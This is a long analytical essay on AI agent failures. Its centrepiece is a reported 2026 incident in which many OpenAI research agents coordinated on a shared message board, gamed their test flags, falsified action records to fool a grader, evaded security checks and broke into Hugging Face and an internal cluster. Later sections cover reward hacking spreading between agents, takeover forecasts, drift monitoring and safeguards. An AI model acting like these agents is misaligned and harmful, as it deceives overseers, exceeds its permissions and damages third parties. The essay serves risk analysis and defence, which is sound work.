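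Agents stuck on these tasks looked for another way to pass. Some noticed that they could leave messages for other agents through a shared internal service, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

The agents could have submitted their flags and stopped. But they had read a paper about the test, which led them to believe that an automated grader would also examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got its flag improperly. They spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the grading, and falsify the record of their actions.

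The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working login details for the site online, and the next day it found a way to read private files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators never learned, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems and had gained full administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert led staff to the activity.

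According to OpenAI, none of this improved the agents' scores.

### Too consistent to be random

The decision to join the attack hardly varied, unlike an erratic agent's harmful actions. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

The message boards also recurred. Agents left notes for one another during training in May, and again in June. OpenAI wiped the old messages on 6 July, and two days later agents had set up two new boards. The agent that started the larger one didn't know about the other, which was five hours older. Behaviour that keeps reappearing from different starting points is probably a tendency of the model. OpenAI's technical report suggests that this tendency arose because the research model had trained while an earlier board existed, and training had sometimes reinforced this kind of improvised communication.

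The agents also worked together for days. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had founded the board, then coordinated hundreds of others. For a while it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Agents agreed on ways to reserve shared tools and veto each other's plans. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the rest. After some pressure from its peers, one of these reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It still had a very large budget left, but it thought it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag too early.

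Much of the work was still muddled. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents overwrote one another's files, ignored requests to pause, and crashed their own runs in failed experiments. In early July, before the attack, they used the shared service so heavily that it broke down, which led to a security investigation.

The agents' largest mistake was the belief in the missing check. Like an erratic agent's errors, it undermined their own task, but almost all of them shared it, so statistically it looks more like bias than variance. It was also hard for them to correct, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run. No agent could find out whether its flag had been enough and then tell the others.

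### Deceiving the grader

At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

This was deliberate deception, but in every case METR saw, the agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts wanted to fool the automated grader, not a person. They also described these plans openly in their reasoning, which anyone with the full transcript could read. An agent trying to keep a secret from its developers would have had good reason to be more careful.

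The distinction between deceiving a grader and deceiving a person offers limited reassurance, because a successful forgery would also have misled anyone who reviewed the same records. Agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies, and in a few cases they tried to deceive people outside OpenAI. One agent, for example, described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics.

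The agents also did not think they had permission, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One explained why it would carry on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. When one suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

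To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators looked at 100 that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
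| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Get their target program reset | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Roughly 60 of them mainly wanted to learn about the grader, and roughly 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. The 66 that wanted infrastructure or credentials come closest to seeking power, but such access is useful for almost any purpose, including cheating, so the figure can't show that they wanted to keep it after the test.

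The break-in fits a pattern that METR had already described in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June and summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When tasks were hard, agents "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July agents overreached on a far larger scale, but METR's account of them describes no clear attempt to gain such power either.

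### How far to trust the findings on motive

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the write-up didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive.

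This bias would probably make motives look more innocent than they were, which matters most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. METR noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out, and the investigators had no time to check the classification of the 100 agents in detail. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, which gives the finding some support, though the company has an interest in the answer.

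Under the agreed scope, nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 to 13 July, so they didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, or what happened the following week, when agents took control of the research cluster. That week is arguably the part most relevant to a takeover, but METR's findings on motive don't cover it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. According to METR, any removals important to the conclusions are disclosed in the report.

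The investigators also could not rerun the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Repeating the test from the same starting point would have been the most direct way to distinguish the model's consistent behavior from what happened by chance that week.

### The case for a blunder

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport argues that agents built on language models will inevitably act erratically because the models produce plausible text without a firm grasp of human norms. He calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give such agents hacking tools and leave them unwatched for days. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes a similar view in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She blames neglect of basic engineering practice and says talk of autonomy or intent helps OpenAI avoid responsibility.

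The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's own account of what it failed to do. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened. OpenAI did not use its system for monitoring models' reasoning on this test, and it says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

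California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it failed to stop its agents and deceived the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

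Negligence explains very well why the agents got so far, but not why they attacked anyone. Newport attributes the attack to their unpredictable output, but an unpredictable system would not have produced over 90% agreement. He also supposes that a model can't tell a plausible plan from an acceptable one, but many of these agents could tell the difference and went ahead anyway.

### The case for reward hacking

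OpenAI calls the agents' conduct reward hacking, made worse by their persistence, unauthorised communication and tendency to adopt one another's goals. Others had reached a similar conclusion before the August reports. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless someone trains them not to.

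The strongest evidence comes from the model's training. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing the original, had broken into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post with tools that couldn't do it. It took control of more of the computer than it was allowed to, changed the time, and was also rewarded. Attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

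This reading explains why the agents were preoccupied with the grader and uninterested in hiding from people. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just* cites related experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which models that had not yet had safety training became more likely to side with a grader against the user or developer. The post says these experiments don't prove what caused the break-in.

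The sacrifices are harder to explain, since an agent that cares only about its score shouldn't give it up for others. Many of the volunteers thought they had already lost, so they had little to lose by volunteering. Training in teamwork may explain some of the other sacrifices, though that is a guess. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes that the unauthorised messaging grew out of this. The agents also took orders from one another too readily. When one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

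### The case for an early form of takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal post not written on behalf of METR, she wrote that compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier hacks typically involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents pursued projects that outlasted any one of them, and they developed ways of altering records that people might also rely on.

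She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to set up a covert operation inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She concedes that the July agents didn't try very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term, but thinks they easily could have if they had focused on fooling human investigators.

The argument depends mostly on that "if". The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate an attack without human direction, but much weaker evidence that they will come to want something that lasts beyond the test. The 50% figure is an impression, as her wording suggests.

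*Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, a forum post written before the August reports, describes how an AI could take over without such a change. The post calls the misalignment "score-seeking" and describes it as less dangerous than scheming. But it argues that a capable enough score-seeker might eventually find that the most reliable way to secure a high score is to take power from the people who could lower it. The post also presents the break-in as a sign that models will try strategies unlike any they learned in training if those strategies promise a better score. OpenAI's later findings weaken that point somewhat, because its models had already practised smaller versions of the same behaviour in training.

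These explanations are largely compatible. Reward hacking best explains what the agents were trying to achieve, and OpenAI's mistakes explain how the agents got so far. The takeover reading is mainly a forecast about these agents' successors.

### Neither erratic nor scheming

The two agents at the invented power plant differed in consistency, goals and honesty. The July agents had traits of both. They were fairly consistent and deceived deliberately, but they wanted a pass mark and made little effort to hide this from people. By Google DeepMind's definition, their conduct was misalignment because they knew it was outside their task. But it wasn't scheming as defined here, since there is no good evidence of a hidden goal.

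Between agents that make random errors and agents that scheme, there is a third kind, which reliably breaks rules and deceives to finish its task. Andon Labs' ruthless shopkeeping agents and the Cornell agents that kept going when a file was missing are somewhat similar. An engineer who looked only for random errors or only for a secret agenda could miss this kind of agent.

The message board also makes it harder to say how long a goal lasts. Each agent's run ended within days, and most seem to have had no goal beyond the test. But they left notes and recruited successors, and some put the group's projects ahead of their own task. "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary," one of them wrote. The group could therefore continue a project for longer than any one agent ran, even if no agent had a long-term goal.

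## How ordinary errors could add up to a catastrophe

None of the cases so far ended in a catastrophe. The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk and the 2003 blackout came closest. In each case, at least one of the four links of a pathway was missing or weak.

| Case | First error | Access | Amplifier | Recovery | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending business, 2025 | Agent expects goods too early | $500 and one machine | None | Failed in many runs | Access: the agent controlled very little |
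| Cornell meltdown tests, 2026 | Agent works around a harmless fault | Files, commands and the internet | None | Agents left half of their unsafe behaviours out of their reports | Amplifier: agents ran one at a time |
| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Agent deletes a live environment | An engineer's permissions | Almost none | 13 hours | Amplifier: little else depended on the service |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Agent deletes the wrong disk | A token for the whole account | Many firms shared one database | Slow but complete | Failed recovery: the host had off-site copies |
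| Knight Capital, 2012 | Technician misses one server | Direct access to exchanges | A fix spread the fault to seven more servers | 45 minutes | Amplifier: most of the loss stayed in one firm |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Program sells regardless of price | $4.1 billion of futures | Other firms' programs | About half an hour | Failed recovery: buyers returned |
| Blackout, 2003 | Alarm software stalls | The operators' alarms | Power moved to other lines | Days, or over a week in parts of Ontario | Failed recovery: most equipment could restart |
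| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Filter reportedly left off | A vent to the open air | Wind | Officials blamed bad meat | Amplifier: anthrax rarely passes between people |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Agents fear a check that didn't exist | The internet and login details found online | A shared message board | Days | Failed recovery: staff could shut the agents out |

Every row has a first error because a list of incidents leaves out the days when nothing went wrong. A weak amplifier stopped the harm from growing in four cases, a working recovery in four, and limited access in one. Some of this was luck, such as the unexpected backups at PocketOS and the wind direction at Sverdlovsk.

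The two worst disasters in the table involved no AI. The cases show that each link can occur, but they provide little evidence of how often all four would occur together.

### Rare errors in large numbers

A rough estimate of how many severe events to expect multiplies three numbers:

expected severe events = actions × chance of a severe error × chance that it goes uncaught

Suppose agents take a billion actions a year, one action in a million contains a severe error, and checks miss one severe error in a hundred. Agents would then make 1,000 severe errors a year, and ten would go uncaught. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for agents that work on live systems.

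The chance that an error goes uncaught may rise as agents do more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work together, warns that agents can act faster and at greater scale than people can meaningfully review. Suppose reviewers can examine a billion actions and catch 99% of the severe errors in them. If agents take a billion actions and make 1,000 severe errors, about 10 go uncaught. If agents take ten billion actions and make severe errors at the same rate, 90% of the actions get no review, and about 9,000 of the 10,000 severe errors go uncaught, 900 times as many as before.

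Even 9,000 severe events would not necessarily add up to a catastrophe. If each one wrecked a turbine or deleted a database, and they were spread over a year and many countries, the damage would be very expensive, but people could repair it one case at a time.

### Errors that happen together

Whether errors happen together matters more for a catastrophe than how many there are on average. Suppose 1,000 power plants each fail one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that 100 or more plants fail on the same day is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. If one shared fault causes all the failures, all the plants fail together one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days. The average is one failed plant a day in both cases.

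Even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that all the plants fail together. If 99% of each plant's failures are independent and 1% come from a shared fault, all 1,000 plants fail together about once in 274 years. If the shared fault accounts for 10%, this happens about once in 27 years. In the 1% case, eliminating every independent failure would cut the average number of failures by 99% but leave the plants just as likely to all fail together.

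The same framework lists several ways agents can come to share faults. Agents with the same base model, training or prompt can have the same blind spots. An agent also tends to assume that a request from another agent is authorised, so a bad instruction can pass through several agents unchecked.

Agents can cause trouble together even when each makes a reasonable choice. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) examines agents that decide separately whether to use a resource with limited capacity. If they all reason alike, they may all choose to use it at once. Larger models overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, although the comparison needs repeating under fully matched conditions, according to the paper. It recommends a random rule, where each agent's probability of using the resource equals the capacity divided by the number of agents. The agents would still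 overload the resource in somewhat less than half of the rounds, but usually only by a small amount.

### Normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how small failures bring down large systems. He argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both terms. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others. When a system has both properties, two small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage can spread before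 anyone works out what is happening.

Agents could increase both. When an agent finds a forgotten token and uses it, it connects two parts of a system that no engineer meant to connect. Because it acts in seconds, a person has less time to step in.

Perrow defines a normal accident more narrowly than the name suggests. In such an accident, he wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), "everyone tries very hard to play safe". He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima because he blamed them on management. Fukushima's owner eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. By this standard, most of the real incidents in the table were not normal accidents either. Knight's staff didn't read the 97 emails, FirstEnergy let its trees grow too tall, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm. This is mildly encouraging, because ordinary care could have prevented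 much of the harm.

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley asked the opposite question, why some organisations that do dangerous work hardly ever have disasters. One of them describes the project in Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. In an emergency, decisions passed to the people who knew most, whatever their rank. Staff trained continuously, and on the carriers one crew member watched while another did a task. These organisations were reluctant to learn by trial and error because a single error might be catastrophic.

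Roberts acknowledges that most of this research looks at organisations chosen because they seem reliable. Organisations that failed may have had the same habits, so this research can't show that the habits prevented disasters.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both theories in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but airlines have remarkably few accidents, while mining, which he rated as less tightly coupled, has always been dangerous. But air traffic control is a poor counterexample to his theory, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. On this view, accidents are not inevitable in any industry, because engineers can choose how tightly to couple the parts.

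Perrow was pessimistic partly because safety devices add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also fail for the same reason as the parts they protect. For example, if one agent checks another's work and both run on the same model, the checker may make the same mistake. Leveson and colleagues agree that backups have these problems, but reply that engineers have better options, such as removing a hazard or simplifying the design.

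The high-reliability research may also be hard to apply to AI, because nobody who deploys a large language model knows it as well as people in high-reliability organisations know their work. Dulac and colleagues quote the research's finding that these people "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that start out behaving differently can acquire the same fault by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents received programming problems with a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code always failed. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty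 test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone in the first experiment, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each team shared a record of the code its members had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when this record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

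When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that all 16 would cheat would be about 3 in 10¹⁹. If each had a 94% chance, it would be 37%. Copying is therefore worse than the shared fault in the power plant example, because it raises the average failure rate as well as making failures happen together.

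Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that accepting a cheat gives other agents a kind of permission, and that the cheat also shows them a method that works. Only the second explanation easily accounts for agents copying rejected cheats.

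Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This last comparison wasn't randomised, so part of the gap may exist because some problems are easier to cheat on than others.

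The habit faded when agents could no longer see the earlier cheat. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

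Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's resistance may depend on the setting.

These experiments are about reward hacking, and no honest solution could pass the tests, which must have made cheating more likely. They are still useful for understanding erratic agents because copying could turn a one-off error into a common one. Suppose one agent happens to get past a locked file by an unsafe route, and the system accepts its work. If other agents read the record and do the same, one agent's random error (variance) becomes a systematic error shared by the group (bias).

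### Random errors have no aim

Even a very large number of random errors might never produce the worst outcome, because far more possible errors would waste a few hours than would black out a country. A scheming agent would look for the worst outcome, choose when to act and hide its preparations. This difference is probably the best reason to worry less about erratic agents than about scheming ones.

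The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He points out that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist cleanup. He writes that AI systems that don't seek power could do a lot of harm, but it is much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain that harm before it became an existential catastrophe, such as the disempowerment of humanity. Shah and colleagues also consider severe harm from AI mistakes significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

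Suppose five barriers stand between an error and a disaster, and each stops 99 errors in 100. If the barriers are independent, about one random error in ten billion gets past all five, while a schemer that had found the gaps might get through on its first attempt.

Carlsmith is probably right about existential catastrophes, and none of the cases suggests that an error could cause one. But a regional power outage that lasts for weeks is also a catastrophe, and errors could cause that more easily than the example suggests.

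*Persistence* gives an agent some of the aim that a random error lacks. The Cornell agents were not trying to do harm, but many of them treated a refusal as something to get around. If persistence gives an agent a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of the five barriers, it gets past all of them once in 100,000 attempts, or 100,000 times as often as a random error. This can happen without the agent aiming for a disaster, as long as it is pursuing something on the other side of the barriers.

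An error can also reverse what a system is optimising for. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes an ordinary bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward during training. People had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the training process pushed the model to produce as much of it as possible. Nobody noticed until training had finished.

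With *wide access*, an agent can cause the worst outcome through fewer errors. Deleting the production database was among the most damaging things an agent could do to PocketOS, and it took a single command.

*Speed* weakens the argument that people would notice in time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and Knight's staff noticed their problem early but couldn't stop it in time. Speed matters less for harm that becomes catastrophic only if it lasts, such as a long power cut, because people have days or weeks to repair the damage.

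*Scale* gives rare errors more chances to occur. At 100 million attempts a year, a one-in-ten-billion accident should happen about once a century, and a one-in-100,000 accident about 1,000 times a year, though operators would presumably add barriers after the first few accidents. The accidents would also be separate, so they would become a catastrophe only if something amplified or connected them.

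Erratic agents are easier to notice than schemers, as Sohl-Dickstein argued, and an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file gives its operators a reason to limit its access. But this advantage is much weaker for correlated failures. If one shared fault causes all the failures at the 1,000 plants, operators may see no failures for years before every plant fails at once.

Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could make fewer errors than people and still cause more harm, if its errors bring down a whole connected system instead of one part. Bales also argues that separate harms can make one another worse. For example, a blackout and a failure of the payment system would be harder to repair if they happened in the same week. Bales aims to show only that such a "polycrisis" is plausible enough to study, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong.

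### How well would people respond?

Carlsmith's argument depends on people noticing harm and containing it. The low-competence post gives reasons to doubt that they would. It argues that most AI takeover stories assume reasonably competent defenders, so the AI has to be brilliant to beat them. It proposes studying what a moderately capable AI could do to a society that responds badly. In its scenarios, officials play down early deaths, or a company rejects a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%.

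The post supports this view with real blunders. At Meta, for instance, a director of alignment couldn't stop an agent from deleting her emails until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. But a list of blunders can't show how often people respond well, and some of the AI systems in its scenarios have plainly bad goals, so they aren't erratic. The post's main recommendation is still sensible, because such scenarios could reveal cheap precautions that nobody would think of while planning for a superintelligence.

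A commenter replies that incompetence also makes extinction less likely. AI research depends on many things working, so a large enough disaster might shut down the chip factories or laboratories before AI became powerful enough to kill everyone. Many disasters could still kill large numbers of people. Another commenter hopes that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful.

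Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have more confidence in institutions, though they also think institutions need serious reform. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They recommend alignment as only one of many defences, and call resilience, roughly a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, "the most neglected component today". The post announces their new research organisation, which will work on resilience, so they have a stake in this claim.

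The table partly supports their view. Recovery stopped the harm from growing in four of the nine cases, and it helped whether the cause was a stalled program, a confused agent or hundreds of agents trying to pass a test. Resilience is therefore useful even when nobody knows why an agent failed.

Slow organisational change delays agents' control of dangerous systems, but it also delays the training, spare equipment and manual procedures that people would need when those agents fail. This is compatible with Pendleton and colleagues' warning about hasty adoption in critical infrastructure, because adoption can be slow compared with progress in AI and still be too fast for the people who would have to repair the damage.

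## Safeguards against erratic agents: drift monitoring, limits and recovery

A company that runs AI agents can watch for signs that their behaviour is getting worse, a practice engineers call *drift monitoring*. It can also set up its systems so that a single bad action does little lasting harm. It needs both because only some errors are preceded by warning signs.

### How a drift monitor works

Suppose one company runs all forty of the hypothetical gas-fired plants and wants to know whether its agents are becoming less dependable. Its engineers might start by counting unusual actions, such as silencing an alarm without opening the maintenance record, or departures from written instructions. They might also give several copies of the agent the same alarm and record how often the diagnoses differ.

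Most companies that monitor language models for drift measure the quality of the models' outputs, often by having another model grade them, according to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026). These measurements can miss a change in how an agent reaches its results. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons than before.

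Next, the engineers set a baseline, the average count during a period when the agents worked well. Then they add up the deviations from it. A standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the number of flagged actions in the latest batch, μ is the baseline, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S is the running total, and the monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, h. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet spell can't offset a later rise in flagged actions.

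In this example, each batch has 100 actions, μ is 1, k is 1 and h is 4. The agent gets worse after the third batch.

| Batch | Flagged actions | Change (x − μ − k) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | +1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | +1 | 4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after four bad batches. One batch with three flags would be weak evidence of drift, because a healthy agent with a 1% flag rate has three or more flags in about one batch in 13. Four such batches in a row are much less likely to happen by chance.

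Real counts vary from batch to batch. If each action has an independent 3% chance of a flag, the alarm takes 4.4 batches on average to go off. A healthy agent would set it off by chance about once in 575 batches, so a company with 1,000 agents that each complete a batch a day would get almost two false alarms daily. Raising h to 8 would make false alarms much rarer, but it would double the wait in the example to eight batches. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay, and warns that engineers may have to redo the calibration after a real change.

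If engineers keep recalculating a drift monitor's baseline from recent data, a slow decline becomes part of the baseline, but if they never recalculate it, every model update may look like drift.

### Whether drift monitors work

In the best recent test, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), three older models had to keep track of something, such as the stock in several warehouses, over 100-turn conversations. With the whole conversation in context, they answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns and only about 10% after turn 20.

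The warning signs barely changed, or changed in the wrong direction. Şenol asked GPT-4o-mini for several answers at each turn, and as its accuracy collapsed, the wording of those answers became more similar. Agreement on the answer itself fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but by then the model had already lost most of its accuracy. A model that has settled on the wrong stock figure can reason from it quite consistently, so comparing repeated runs may not reveal the error.

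The decline also began at the first turn, which left no healthy period for setting a baseline. Şenol therefore kept accuracy high by replacing the conversation history with a correct summary of the stock, then made the questions harder partway through. CUSUM applied to accuracy caught 6 of 18 such changes for one model and 1 of 18 for another within 33 turns. A rule based on the coherence of the reasoning, which needs no answer key, caught 11 and 16, but it raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where the difficulty hadn't changed.

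Drift is hard to detect partly because one conversation contains too little data. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor watching a single conversation could reliably detect a drop in accuracy only if it was about 50 percentage points or more. With six conversations pooled, it could detect a drop of 20 points, and with 18, a drop of 10.

Pooling works well for a fault that many agents share, which is also the kind most likely to cause a catastrophe, but badly for a fault in only one agent. If one plant's agent goes from one flag per 100 actions to three, the average over all forty plants rises only from 1 to 1.05. To catch that, the company would have to monitor each agent as well as the whole group, and accept more false alarms.

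Anthropic had trouble recognising a shared fault in its own coding agent in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes it made between 4 March and 16 April. One introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so Claude carried on without remembering why it had chosen its approach. (The invented plant agent raised the load on its turbine for the same reason.) At first, staff struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither their tests nor their own use of the product reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

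*Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift begins after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure comes from a simulation and shouldn't guide the choice of threshold. Operators will mostly have to measure drift in their own agents.

A drift alarm is also useful only if someone or something acts on it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports a test in which a drift detector added a warning to the prompts of six commercial models. The warning changed their behaviour only modestly, and the effect depended on the kind of behaviour. Removing some of an agent's permissions until a person has reviewed the logs is probably a stronger response than telling the agent that it is drifting.

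### When there is no trend to detect

The monitor in the example would have counted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS as one flagged action in a batch of 100, which equals the baseline, so S would have stayed at 0. Even an instant alarm would have come after the data had been deleted.

A company needs protections against errors like this that are in place before the action or still work after it. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommend many of them in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but many companies already use them for tasks well beyond that.

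| Protection | Link of the pathway it cuts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Access | The agent gets stuck more often, and staff must predict what it will need |
| Approval for irreversible actions | First error, before it takes effect | Reviewers' time and attention |
| Delay before an action becomes final | Failed recovery | Urgent deletions have to wait |
| Rate limits | Amplifier | Legitimate bulk work slows down |
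| Separate backups | Failed recovery | Storage, and the loss of work since the last copy |
| Rehearsed rollback | Failed recovery | Staff time and planned interruptions |
| Staged release of updates | Amplifier | Fixes arrive later, and staff run two versions |

Narrow permissions are the most dependable of these safeguards because they work even if nobody notices the error. The agencies also suggest issuing credentials when an agent needs them for a high-impact action and letting them expire when the job is done.

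Permissions are hard to keep narrow because narrow permissions interrupt people's work every day, while the accident they prevent may never happen. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June nearly half of the people who used the coding agent from the command line had written standing rules that let it run practically any command without asking.

### What people can undo

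A company that wants to require approval only for irreversible actions must first identify them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how fully their effects can be reversed. Of these tools, 333 only read information. The least reversible class held 115 (57%) of the other 203, including any tool that sends content to outsiders, since people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted.

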